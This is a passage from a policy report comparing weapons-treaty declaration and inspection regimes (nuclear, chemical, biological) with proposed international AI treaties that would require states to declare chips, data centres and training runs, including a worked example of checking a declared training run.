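Secrecy is also easier to justify here than after a reactor accident, because a flaw in cryptography, unlike radiation, becomes more dangerous as more people understand it, until users have replaced the affected systems. The United States would therefore have good reason to withhold the method from China even if it wanted Chinese hospitals to be safe. It might also want to exploit the flaw itself, since intelligence agencies use such flaws to read other countries' messages. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for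 that purpose.

A government can warn others about an attack without revealing how it works. On 2 December the US National Security Agency publicly urged the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards, which the companies say the weaknesses do not affect. Any foreign government could read this advice and follow it. An international duty to warn could require only this kind of protective advice for every affected state, with no details of the attack. However, rival researchers can still infer from the advice which group of algorithms to examine.

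Private companies made this discovery and chose to announce it. If a state-owned laboratory had made it, its government could have passed the result to an intelligence service, and other states would not have known to ask about it.

Britain received enough information to assess the discovery for itself, but this depended on its close intelligence relationship with the United States and the US government's decision to share the information. Governments that were not briefed had to decide from the public notices alone how urgently to replace the encryption in their banks and ministries.

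## Declarations and inspections under weapons treaties

Three weapons treaties call for governments to provide ongoing information about their own programmes, rather than warnings of single incidents. Under the nuclear and chemical treaties, states list sites and materials, and international inspectors visit the sites. The biological treaty has no inspectors, so it relies on yearly forms that members fill in about themselves. Governments have lied under all three treaties, and outsiders usually found out from samples, defectors or a new government's files.

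### What states declare about nuclear research

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. This agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

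A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the operator's accounts, and install cameras and seals. This works well at declared plants, but for decades inspectors rarely looked anywhere else. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting regularly.

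In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that states can add to their safeguards agreements. Thirteen EU countries signed theirs together the next year (text in Centre for International Law, *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement*, 1998). Under Article 2 of the model, states must provide a map of each nuclear site, a description of every building on it, the scale of operations at factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, and approved plans for the next ten years.

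States must also declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is present. Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes this duty as applying to government-controlled research. Article 2 also covers other research, but less strictly.

| | Research that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others do on its behalf | Other research |
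|---|---|---|
| Duty | The state must declare it | The state must make "every reasonable effort" to declare it |
| Subjects | Every main stage of the fuel cycle, including reactors and fuel | Only enrichment, reprocessing and some waste processing |
| Place | Anywhere, including abroad | Within the country |
| Detail | General description and location | Same |

A government should know what it pays for, but it may have no legal power to question a private laboratory. The stricter duty covers private contractors, as the Council of Europe convention's test does, so an AI treaty with the same wording would cover OpenAI's classified work for the Pentagon. A company in which a state fund holds a small stake would probably fall under the weaker duty.

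The protocol requires little detail about research, and a few sentences and an address may be enough. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gives governments a common format. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and updates are due by 15 May each year. States do not have to declare theoretical or basic scientific research. A similar exclusion for AI would cause trouble, because the same experiment can be both basic research and a step towards a product.

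Even this limited duty has exposed secret work at a state laboratory. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the state-run Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. The government said it had not known about the experiments. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not send the case to the UN Security Council. Having to sign a complete declaration had given officials a reason to question their own scientists. The board's mild response probably made it easier for other governments to admit similar lapses.

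### How inspectors check a nuclear declaration

The Additional Protocol lets IAEA inspectors ask for complementary access, meaning visits beyond their routine inspections. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The protocol forbids the IAEA from verifying declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot routinely visit every declared laboratory.

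Inspectors' powers depend on the location. At a nuclear site, they can enter any building to check for undeclared material or activity. They can visit a declared research laboratory elsewhere only if there is an unanswered question or an inconsistency in the state's account. If the state cannot let them in, it must try to satisfy them by other means. They can also ask to visit a place that the state has never declared, but only to take environmental samples, and the state may offer a neighbouring location if it cannot provide access. States therefore have a strict duty to declare the research they fund, but inspectors have a fairly weak right to check it.

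Under Article 7, a host can ask for managed access to keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. The IAEA and the host then agree on what inspectors will see. The arrangements must still let the IAEA obtain credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

If the IAEA suspected that a state laboratory had enriched uranium with the industrial lasers it makes, the host could cover the lasers, turn off the screens and route inspectors away from the design office. Inspectors could then wipe benches and ventilation ducts with cotton cloths and send the cloths for analysis, which can identify microscopic particles of enriched uranium years after an experiment. The inspectors would learn whether anyone had enriched uranium there without learning how the lasers worked.

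On 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had additional protocols in force, according to IAEA figures. The protocol affects what inspectors can conclude. For 2024, in 31 states that had comprehensive agreements but no protocol, the IAEA concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful activities and could not rule out undeclared material.

Inspectors also depend on the host's continuing consent. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work, and the IAEA then inspected and found violations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). In February 2026, after attacks on its territory, Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran that month, so it could no longer check for itself what remained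 at the sites.

### What the nuclear-weapon states leave out

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only under voluntary offer agreements. Each government offers a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA picks a few to inspect. The government can later withdraw material from safeguards. NEI Magazine notes that the agency cannot visit all nuclear facilities in these countries, so its yearly conclusion covers only the facilities it selected.

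In the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared that inspections would burden their companies but not their American competitors. In response, the United States offered to put its own civilian plants under safeguards. The resulting agreements were never meant to reveal weapons programmes.

The five nuclear-weapon states also have additional protocols, but with large gaps. The American protocol, which the State Department explains article by article in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), contains nearly the whole model text, but it lets the United States decide for itself whether to exclude any activity of direct national security significance, along with associated locations and information. China's protocol mostly covers activities connected with countries that do not have nuclear weapons. The nuclear regime thus requires fuller disclosure from states that have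 given up nuclear weapons than from those with the largest programmes, which choose much of what they disclose.

An AI agreement could easily end up with a similar division. The United States and China might offer civilian data centres for inspection and keep military ones off the list, while smaller countries declared everything. The nuclear treaty's unequal duties were defensible partly because most members had no nuclear weapons and promised not to build any. AI has no such dividing line, since dozens of governments already run AI programmes and none has promised to stop.

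### Chemical stockpiles and chemical factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every party. It entered into force in 1997, and 193 states belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that implements it.

A new party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare whether it has any chemical weapons. If it does, it must give their location and quantity, a detailed inventory and a plan to destroy them. It must also declare any production facilities it has had since 1946. Article III also covers laboratories and test sites built or used primarily to develop chemical weapons over the same period, so a government must declare such a centre even if it never produced a usable weapon.

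Eight states have declared stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes under the Chemical Weapons Convention. India, which had previously denied having chemical weapons, declared over 1,000 tonnes in 1997. By July 2023 states had destroyed everything they had declared, as Algeria's delegate noted in the United Nations' *Syria's Declaration on Chemical Weapons Programme 'Cannot Be Considered Accurate'*. The treaty's success depends, however, on states declaring what they have.

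The convention also covers ordinary industry, because many chemicals that can kill people also go into pesticides, plastics and ink. It sorts the chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and commercial use, and sets a reporting threshold for each:

- Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as medicine and protection.
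- For most Schedule 2 chemicals, a plant that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne a year must report.
- For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large amounts, a plant must report if it produces more than 30 tonnes a year.
- Many other factories must report if they make more than 200 tonnes a year of certain organic chemicals.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies report to their own government, which declares the sites to the OPCW every year. The duty to report depends on the chemicals a plant handles, not on whether a ministry, a sovereign wealth fund or a family owns it. Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of several thousand. This is enough to give an honest company a reason to keep good records, but a small undeclared plant will not be on the inspectors' list.

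### Challenge inspections and confidentiality

Challenge inspections cover undeclared sites. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in that party's territory. Wasil and colleagues say the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can still stop the inspection if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous or abusive.

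The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It must take the team to the site's perimeter within 36 hours of arrival and allow some access inside within 108 hours. Inspectors watch the exits while they wait and may examine departing vehicles, though not people or their private cars. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

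The host may manage access here too, and the convention is unusually specific about how. The host can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains substances relevant to the treaty. In a large complex it can limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random, and in exceptional cases it can admit only one inspector to a room. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

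Random selection is especially useful for sites with hundreds of similar rooms. If a complex has 100 buildings and 10 contain banned equipment, inspectors who pick 20 at random have about a 90% chance of entering at least one of the 10. The host can keep the other 80 buildings closed, but it does not know in advance which ones they will be.

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal intelligence to support it. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence, although it had days to move the evidence. The power to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody has tested whether a determined host would cooperate.

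The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex makes it easier for governments and companies to report. The OPCW may require only the information it needs for its work. It classifies declarations at one of three levels, and its staff must keep secrets even after they leave. Other parties to the convention can receive much of the declared data, but they must protect it too. South Korea destroyed its stockpile under these rules without publicly acknowledging that it had one, and the OPCW calls it only "a State Party" in its documents. This secrecy helped the inspectors get a declaration they could check, but it also kept South Korean citizens from learning officially what their government had made.

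### Syria's repeatedly amended declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American military action. The previous month, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin had struck Ghouta, near Damascus, and reportedly killed more than 1,000 people, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). President Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It also declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader* (2025). An international operation shipped the declared stockpile abroad, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria eventually listed.

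The OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria declared, though many people took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left. Its experts soon found problems with the declaration. Most of their samples contained chemicals that it did not explain, according to the OPCW's *Conclusions on the Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (2016). Syria had first declared four chemical warfare agents and then added a fifth, but the samples pointed to five more. Syria admitted research on one further agent, and inspectors still had no adequate explanation for four.

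Much of the dispute over Syria's chemical weapons declarations concerned a state laboratory, the Scientific Studies and Research Centre. Syria declared some parts of it, but the OPCW concluded that Syria should declare all the relevant parts. Syrian officials also changed their account several times, could not produce original documents and kept inspectors away from the programme's senior leaders. In 2020 the OPCW reported signs that a plant Syria had declared as never used had produced nerve agents or filled weapons with them (UN News, *Given gaps, inconsistencies, Syria's declarations on chemical weapons programme*, 2020).

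Syria's amendments to its chemical weapons declaration resolved few of the open issues. It had amended the declaration 17 times by January 2022, and 20 of 24 issues remained open, according to Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022). By the time Assad fell in December 2024, Syria had made 20 amendments, and 19 of 26 issues were still open. Inspectors were raising new issues about as fast as they closed old ones. Earlier in December 2024, Syria's delegate had told the Security Council that the country had met all its obligations.

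Syria's new government let inspectors interview former weapons experts and copy the old government's files. In addition to the 26 declared locations, more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these other locations. The UN's disarmament chief said some of the rockets were of the type that struck Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Britain's delegate called the find further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world, while Russia's said the OPCW had compromised itself and that others should check its findings carefully.

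Syria amended the declaration again on 15 June to add a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August it destroyed 42 aerial bombs while inspectors watched. The work is slow even with a cooperative government. In January 2026 inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and a team identified more suspected production equipment in early November, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA. The OPCW is also short of money because members, especially the United States, have paid their dues late, and it may have to reduce its deployments in Syria (Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

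In 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office until it completed its declaration. They restored those rights on 9 July 2026, although 19 issues were still open (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). The OPCW cited a significant change in circumstances, according to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026). Continuing the suspension would have punished the current government, which opened the files, for the lies of the previous government. However, restoring the rights replaced the original test of completeness with a judgment about cooperation.

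For more than a decade, the OPCW could show from samples that Syria's declaration was wrong, but not how much Syria had left out or where it was. Inspectors learned that mainly from people and documents, which they could not reach until the government changed.

### Yearly forms under the biological treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and requires parties to destroy any they have (United Nations (2025)). It entered into force in 1975 and had 190 parties by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. It created no inspectorate and does not require parties to declare stockpiles.

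In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention made a political commitment to exchange information every year through confidence-building measures, and they expanded the reporting forms in 1991. The forms are due by 15 April each year and cover high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine factories and any past weapons programmes.

The closest existing model for a yearly report on military AI is the Biological Weapons Convention's declaration form on national biodefence research. A government must state whether it has a programme and, if so, describe its aims, main research, funding and use of contractors. For each main facility, the government gives the location, the laboratory floor area at each containment level, the number of military and civilian staff, their scientific fields and the publication policy. An equivalent form for AI could replace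 floor area with computing capacity and keep most of the other questions.

The confidence-building measure (CBM) forms under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would be more useful if more governments filed them. About 80 parties, fewer than half, filed in a typical year in the late 2010s. Participation passed half in the early 2020s, but a large minority still files nothing. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*, the UN's online portal, lists who has filed in 2026 but publishes a return only if the government agrees.

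*BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also points to doubts about whether the returns are accurate and complete, and notes that few people analyse them. No official body checks the answers. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the United States had left its agencies' secret biodefence projects out of its returns, including work on a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The US government said the projects were defensive and legal. But other governments could not judge whether projects they did not know about were defensive, which is the kind of doubt the biodefence form should remove.

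Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared inspections could expose companies' proprietary information. The parties are negotiating again, and a 2025 draft included possible legally binding measures (CBW Events), but decisions require consensus, so any one party can block an agreement.

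### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1973 and 1974, as it prepared to ratify the treaty, its leaders created Biopreparat, which was nominally part of the civilian microbiology industry. Biopreparat made real vaccines and antibiotics, but a general ran it, the defence ministry set many of its tasks, and its scientists worked on weapons based on plague, anthrax and smallpox. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Its plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have produced anthrax by the tonne in wartime.

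The civilian cover worked because the equipment had both civilian and military uses. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and a laboratory that studies dangerous diseases needs high containment in either case. Many lower-level employees did not know the purpose of their work.

An accident nearly exposed the wider programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but the treaty gave them no right to visit, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

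When the yearly forms began in 1987, the Soviet Union filed returns that described no weapons work. Filing may have helped it, because governments that filed looked more open than the many that did not. The forms did not yet cover biodefence programmes or past weapons work, so the Soviet Union could list a Biopreparat institute simply as a research centre.

The Soviet biological weapons programme lost its civilian cover in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American leaders pressed the Soviet government privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites, knowing from Pasechnik where to look. Their hosts insisted that the work was defensive and kept some areas closed, but the experts still saw aerosol test chambers and production capacity that vaccine research did not seem to need.

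In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. That year, on the new form for declaring past activities, Russia acknowledged offensive work from 1946 until March 1992 but gave little information about how much Biopreparat had produced. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States later that year and supplied much of what outsiders know. Russia's military laboratories stayed closed to foreign visitors, so outsiders still cannot tell whether the 1992 account was complete.

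### What made governments disclose

The fullest disclosures have come from governments that had already decided to give up a programme. South Africa dismantled six nuclear weapons and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. When it announced the dismantling in 1993, it gave the IAEA the operating records of its enrichment plant and let inspectors talk to staff. The inspectors compared the uranium the plant should have produced with the uranium they found and judged the account consistent.

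External pressure has produced large but incomplete declarations. Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004, while seeking an end to sanctions. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared mustard-gas shells that he had kept back. Gaddafi and Syria's Bashar al-Assad both gave up enough to win the immediate benefit and kept a reserve. States will therefore probably make only partial declarations if a treaty gives them the whole reward as soon as they declare.

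The wording of a treaty's questions also affects what states disclose. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to declare whether it has chemical weapons, so in 1997 India had to admit that it did, lie or stay outside the treaty. The biological treaty's questions are vaguer, so a party can skip its yearly form or describe a weapons institute as a research centre. Even under the chemical treaty, inspectors needed samples before anyone could prove that Syria's answers were false.

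### Where AI differs

Drafts of AI treaties borrow declarations, thresholds and challenge inspections from these regimes, but inspectors can establish less about software than about physical weapons. The 42 Syrian bombs no longer exist, whereas a government that deleted a dangerous model in front of inspectors could keep a perfect copy elsewhere. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on a memory card. Under the chemical treaty's rules for monitoring exits, which exempt people and private cars, an employee could carry that card out in a pocket.

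Training a model leaves no residue like uranium dust or the breakdown products of sarin. Weapons inspectors in Syria could arrive years late and still find evidence in a buried barrel. Computers can log what they ran, but the operator can delete or falsify the logs unless someone has secured them beforehand. An AI inspectorate would therefore need access before and during training.

Hardware is a better starting point for inspections than data or algorithms. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. They expect that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing within a few years, using special hardware and secure ways to check computations. They also assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to spread training across many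 smaller sites, so inspectors could not look only at the largest ones.

Most AI chips serve civilian uses. A uranium enrichment plant has only a few possible purposes, while a data centre may run a bank's chatbot and train a military model on the same day. AI chips are therefore more like the fermenters of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could also serve civilian purposes, than like a stock of nerve gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial answer, since it makes a plant reportable because of the chemicals it handles and leaves inspectors to check its purpose. A similar threshold for chips would require declarations from thousands of innocent companies, and each declaration would show only what a site could do.

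Managed access would also be harder in a data centre than in a chemical plant, where the host can cover secret equipment and still let inspectors test for a banned substance. In a data centre, the secret is often the computation that inspectors need to check. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that a visit to the computers does not expose an unrelated military secret. A defence ministry could do this for new buildings, but the advice would not help with a classified machine like France's Asgard, where the models are secret.

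People may be a more dependable source of information. A large training run involves engineers, chip suppliers and electricity companies, and some of them will know what it was for. A treaty could give inspectors the right to interview staff in private and forbid governments from punishing them for answering. Pasechnik had to flee the Soviet Union to reveal its biological weapons programme, and Syrian chemical weapons experts spoke freely to inspectors only after Assad had gone.

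## Proposed declarations of AI computing and training

Researchers have drafted AI treaties in which states would declare their chips, data centres and training runs, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks and factories. Three proposals from 2025 differ widely in how much they would require governments to disclose.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence because it thinks such AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would ban the largest training runs and put the United States and China in charge. They concede that the political will for it does not exist.

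*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers could keep training large models unless AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, judged the risk unacceptable. In their Oxford report of July 2025, Harack and colleagues examine which kinds of agreement states could check, rather than drafting a treaty. They assume that each side will cheat if it can get away with it.

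### What a state would declare

Chips are the easiest item to count. Scher and colleagues measure them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 990 trillion operations a second. Within 120 days of their proposed treaty taking effect, each state would give the treaty body a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, listing the chips' location, type, quantity, connections to each other and, where they exist, serial numbers. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within the country. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty body had certified its destruction.

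Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the register would include many universities and medium-sized companies. States would have to put all these clusters in declared data centres that inspectors can reach, perhaps within 12 hours of an international airport.

The treaty body would need a separate declaration of training runs to learn how a state uses its chips. Under the MIRI draft, a state would report a training run above the monitoring threshold before the run starts and provide the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP.

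Model evaluations, which test what a finished or partly trained model can do, come closer to what other governments worry about. Scholefield and colleagues propose that AI safety institutes evaluate large models during development, but they acknowledge that the science is immature. Small changes to a test's wording can alter the result, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. They cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless. This assumes that the tester wants the model to do well, but a state that wanted to hide a capability would have a reason to test it badly.

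The MIRI draft also covers research, because better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. The draft would restrict work on more efficient training, on training spread across unmonitored sites and on better AI chips. The treaty body would ban some of this work, and states would have to let it review the rest.

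To check a research declaration, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track many of them. They admit that a small team with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice. Governments would probably resist this declaration more than any other, because it would collect a country's most valuable unpublished ideas in one office.

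### Thresholds, recipients and checks

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | AI safety institutes would set and revise it | None |
| Who receives the data | A treaty body, which informs the United States and China | AI safety institutes, private auditors and an authority for cloud reports | The verifying side gets test results without the underlying data |
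| Main checks | Resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, repeat runs | Model tests, audits, customs and financial records, inspections | Cryptographic records that a jointly run data centre tests |
| Military and state sites | Covered, with lighter access at sensitive sites | "Ideally" covered | Methods intended to work at secret sites |

The MIRI thresholds are low by current standards. Switzerland's Apertus, trained with about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal, and a 30-billion-parameter national model trained with 1.8 × 10²² FLOP would have needed approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. These thresholds determine how large the register must be. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster too small to require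 declaration could not easily break the ban.

Other proposals are more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the MIRI draft and the Oxford report. Four specify a threshold above which they would ban training, and these thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

The threshold for declaration, whatever its level, would have to fall as algorithms improved. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the head of the treaty body could lower it immediately for 30 days in an emergency, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it lower. A sudden change might leave a state's previously complete declaration missing dozens of entries, so a workable treaty would need a grace period for adding them.

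Who receives a declaration matters as much as the threshold for making one. The MIRI draft would require American and Chinese inspectors to be on site for every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and to approve it in writing. The treaty body would also pass information about declared runs to both governments. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, but a French or Thai laboratory would still be giving access to its code to a body controlled by the two strongest AI powers, either of which could block the project.

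Scholefield and colleagues propose dividing the work among more institutions. AI safety institutes would examine the inner workings of models, accredited private firms would audit developers' security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers use. An international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. This approach is less intrusive, but an institute may only be able to test models from its own country in depth, so other governments would have to accept its findings, even when the institute's own government owns the developer.

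Reports from cloud companies have a similar gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that financial regulators can learn about transactions from banks, but computing that an organisation runs on its own premises passes through no intermediary. A cloud company could report on a start-up that rents its chips, but not on France's Asgard, which the defence ministry runs for itself.

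### Military and state-owned sites

The MIRI draft applies to each state and to "any entity within its jurisdiction", so the tests of shares, votes and board seats that trade agreements use to identify state-owned companies would not matter. A sovereign fund's AI company, a university and an army would all have to appear on the register if they had enough chips.

Scher and colleagues expect militaries and intelligence agencies to object, and some of these agencies' machines may have nothing to do with AI. The draft therefore allows more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other members may find this unfair. These allowances apply only to chip monitoring. The article on training has no matching clause for military sites, so a run of 10²³ FLOP on Asgard would apparently still need American and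 Chinese inspectors on site.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues "would ideally apply" to public and private models, whether civilian or military. They do not explain how anyone would audit a secret military model, but they cite a suggestion that public auditors with security clearances should handle the most sensitive tests. That could work within one country, but Russia, for example, might not trust a report by a cleared French auditor.

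Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces will depend on AI and that a treaty may have to cover even very sensitive uses. They are optimistic about checking data centres, but they expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, even after five years of serious effort, because weapons move around and their owners will not let rivals examine them. A treaty could therefore cover the data centre that trains a drone's software well before it covered the drone itself.

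### Testing a declaration of 20,000 chips

Suppose a state declares that its national laboratory trained a model on 20,000 chips over 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, slightly more than an H100. Utilisation, the share of that peak speed which training really used, was 40%. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

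This is about ten times the computing behind Apertus and six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

An inspector could start with invoices, customs entries and the manufacturer's sales records. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 20,000 H100s would cost about $625 million, which would be hard to leave out of a laboratory's accounts. The records would confirm how many chips the laboratory bought and of what type, which determines their peak speed. The inspector could then calculate the most computing the chips could do, which for 20,000 H100s is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

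How much this helps depends on the treaty's ceiling. At 40% utilisation, the chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a count of the chips would be almost enough to verify compliance with a ban at that level. They would pass the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 35 hours. Because almost any large site could exceed such a low ceiling in a weekend, inspectors would also have to find out what the chips are doing.

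Electricity use provides a second test. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so this site should draw about 20 megawatts and use about 43 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. The table applies both tests to several ways the declaration could be wrong.

| What really happened | True total (FLOP) | Purchase records | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory used 30,000 chips | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | Would show it, if the seller recorded the sale | Would show it: about 65 gigawatt-hours |
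| Training lasted 180 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Would miss it | Would show that the chips kept working, but not at what |
| Utilisation was 50% | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | Would miss it | Would probably miss it |
| The chips used 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Would miss it | Would probably miss it |
| A second, equal site trained the same model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Would show it only if the records were complete | Would show it only if inspectors knew which meter to read |

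The 180-day case is a serious weakness. If the chips still drew 20 megawatts after day 90, the laboratory could say that it had finished training and was running the model for users. Neither an invoice nor an electricity bill could disprove this. The 8-bit case is partly a drafting problem. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a treaty has to say how to count operations at different precisions. The MIRI draft counts the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations.

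The second site is the hardest problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for 50 clusters of this size. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, although it did not attempt to find every site.

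Satellites could probably find a second site of 20 megawatts if nobody tried to hide it, because large data centres need unusual cooling equipment. One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. At 1 megawatt, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. Electricity records can also be inconclusive, because crypto mines and factories draw steady power too, and a site with its own generators may not appear in a utility's records. If a state deliberately concealed a site or divided the work among smaller ones, inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

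State ownership weakens both tests further. A government may control the laboratory, the electricity company and the customs service, and therefore every domestic record an inspector asks for. Records from foreign suppliers are better evidence. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three firms make the high-speed memory they need. Foreign suppliers' records will become less useful where states build their own supply chains, as China is doing. If a laboratory rents chips abroad, its own invoices and meters would not show them, so the inspector would need the cloud provider's records.

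### What a declaration gives away

Governments have good reasons to resist such declarations. A rival could use a count of a military laboratory's chips to estimate how far ahead or behind it is. Training code and data are among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

Location may be the most dangerous item to declare, as the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres showed. The MIRI register would give the address of every large cluster in the country. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to watch, and easier to disable if a state breaks the treaty, but a defence ministry could reasonably call the register a target list for the same reason. Harack and colleagues add that addresses would help someone planning a cyberattack in peacetime.

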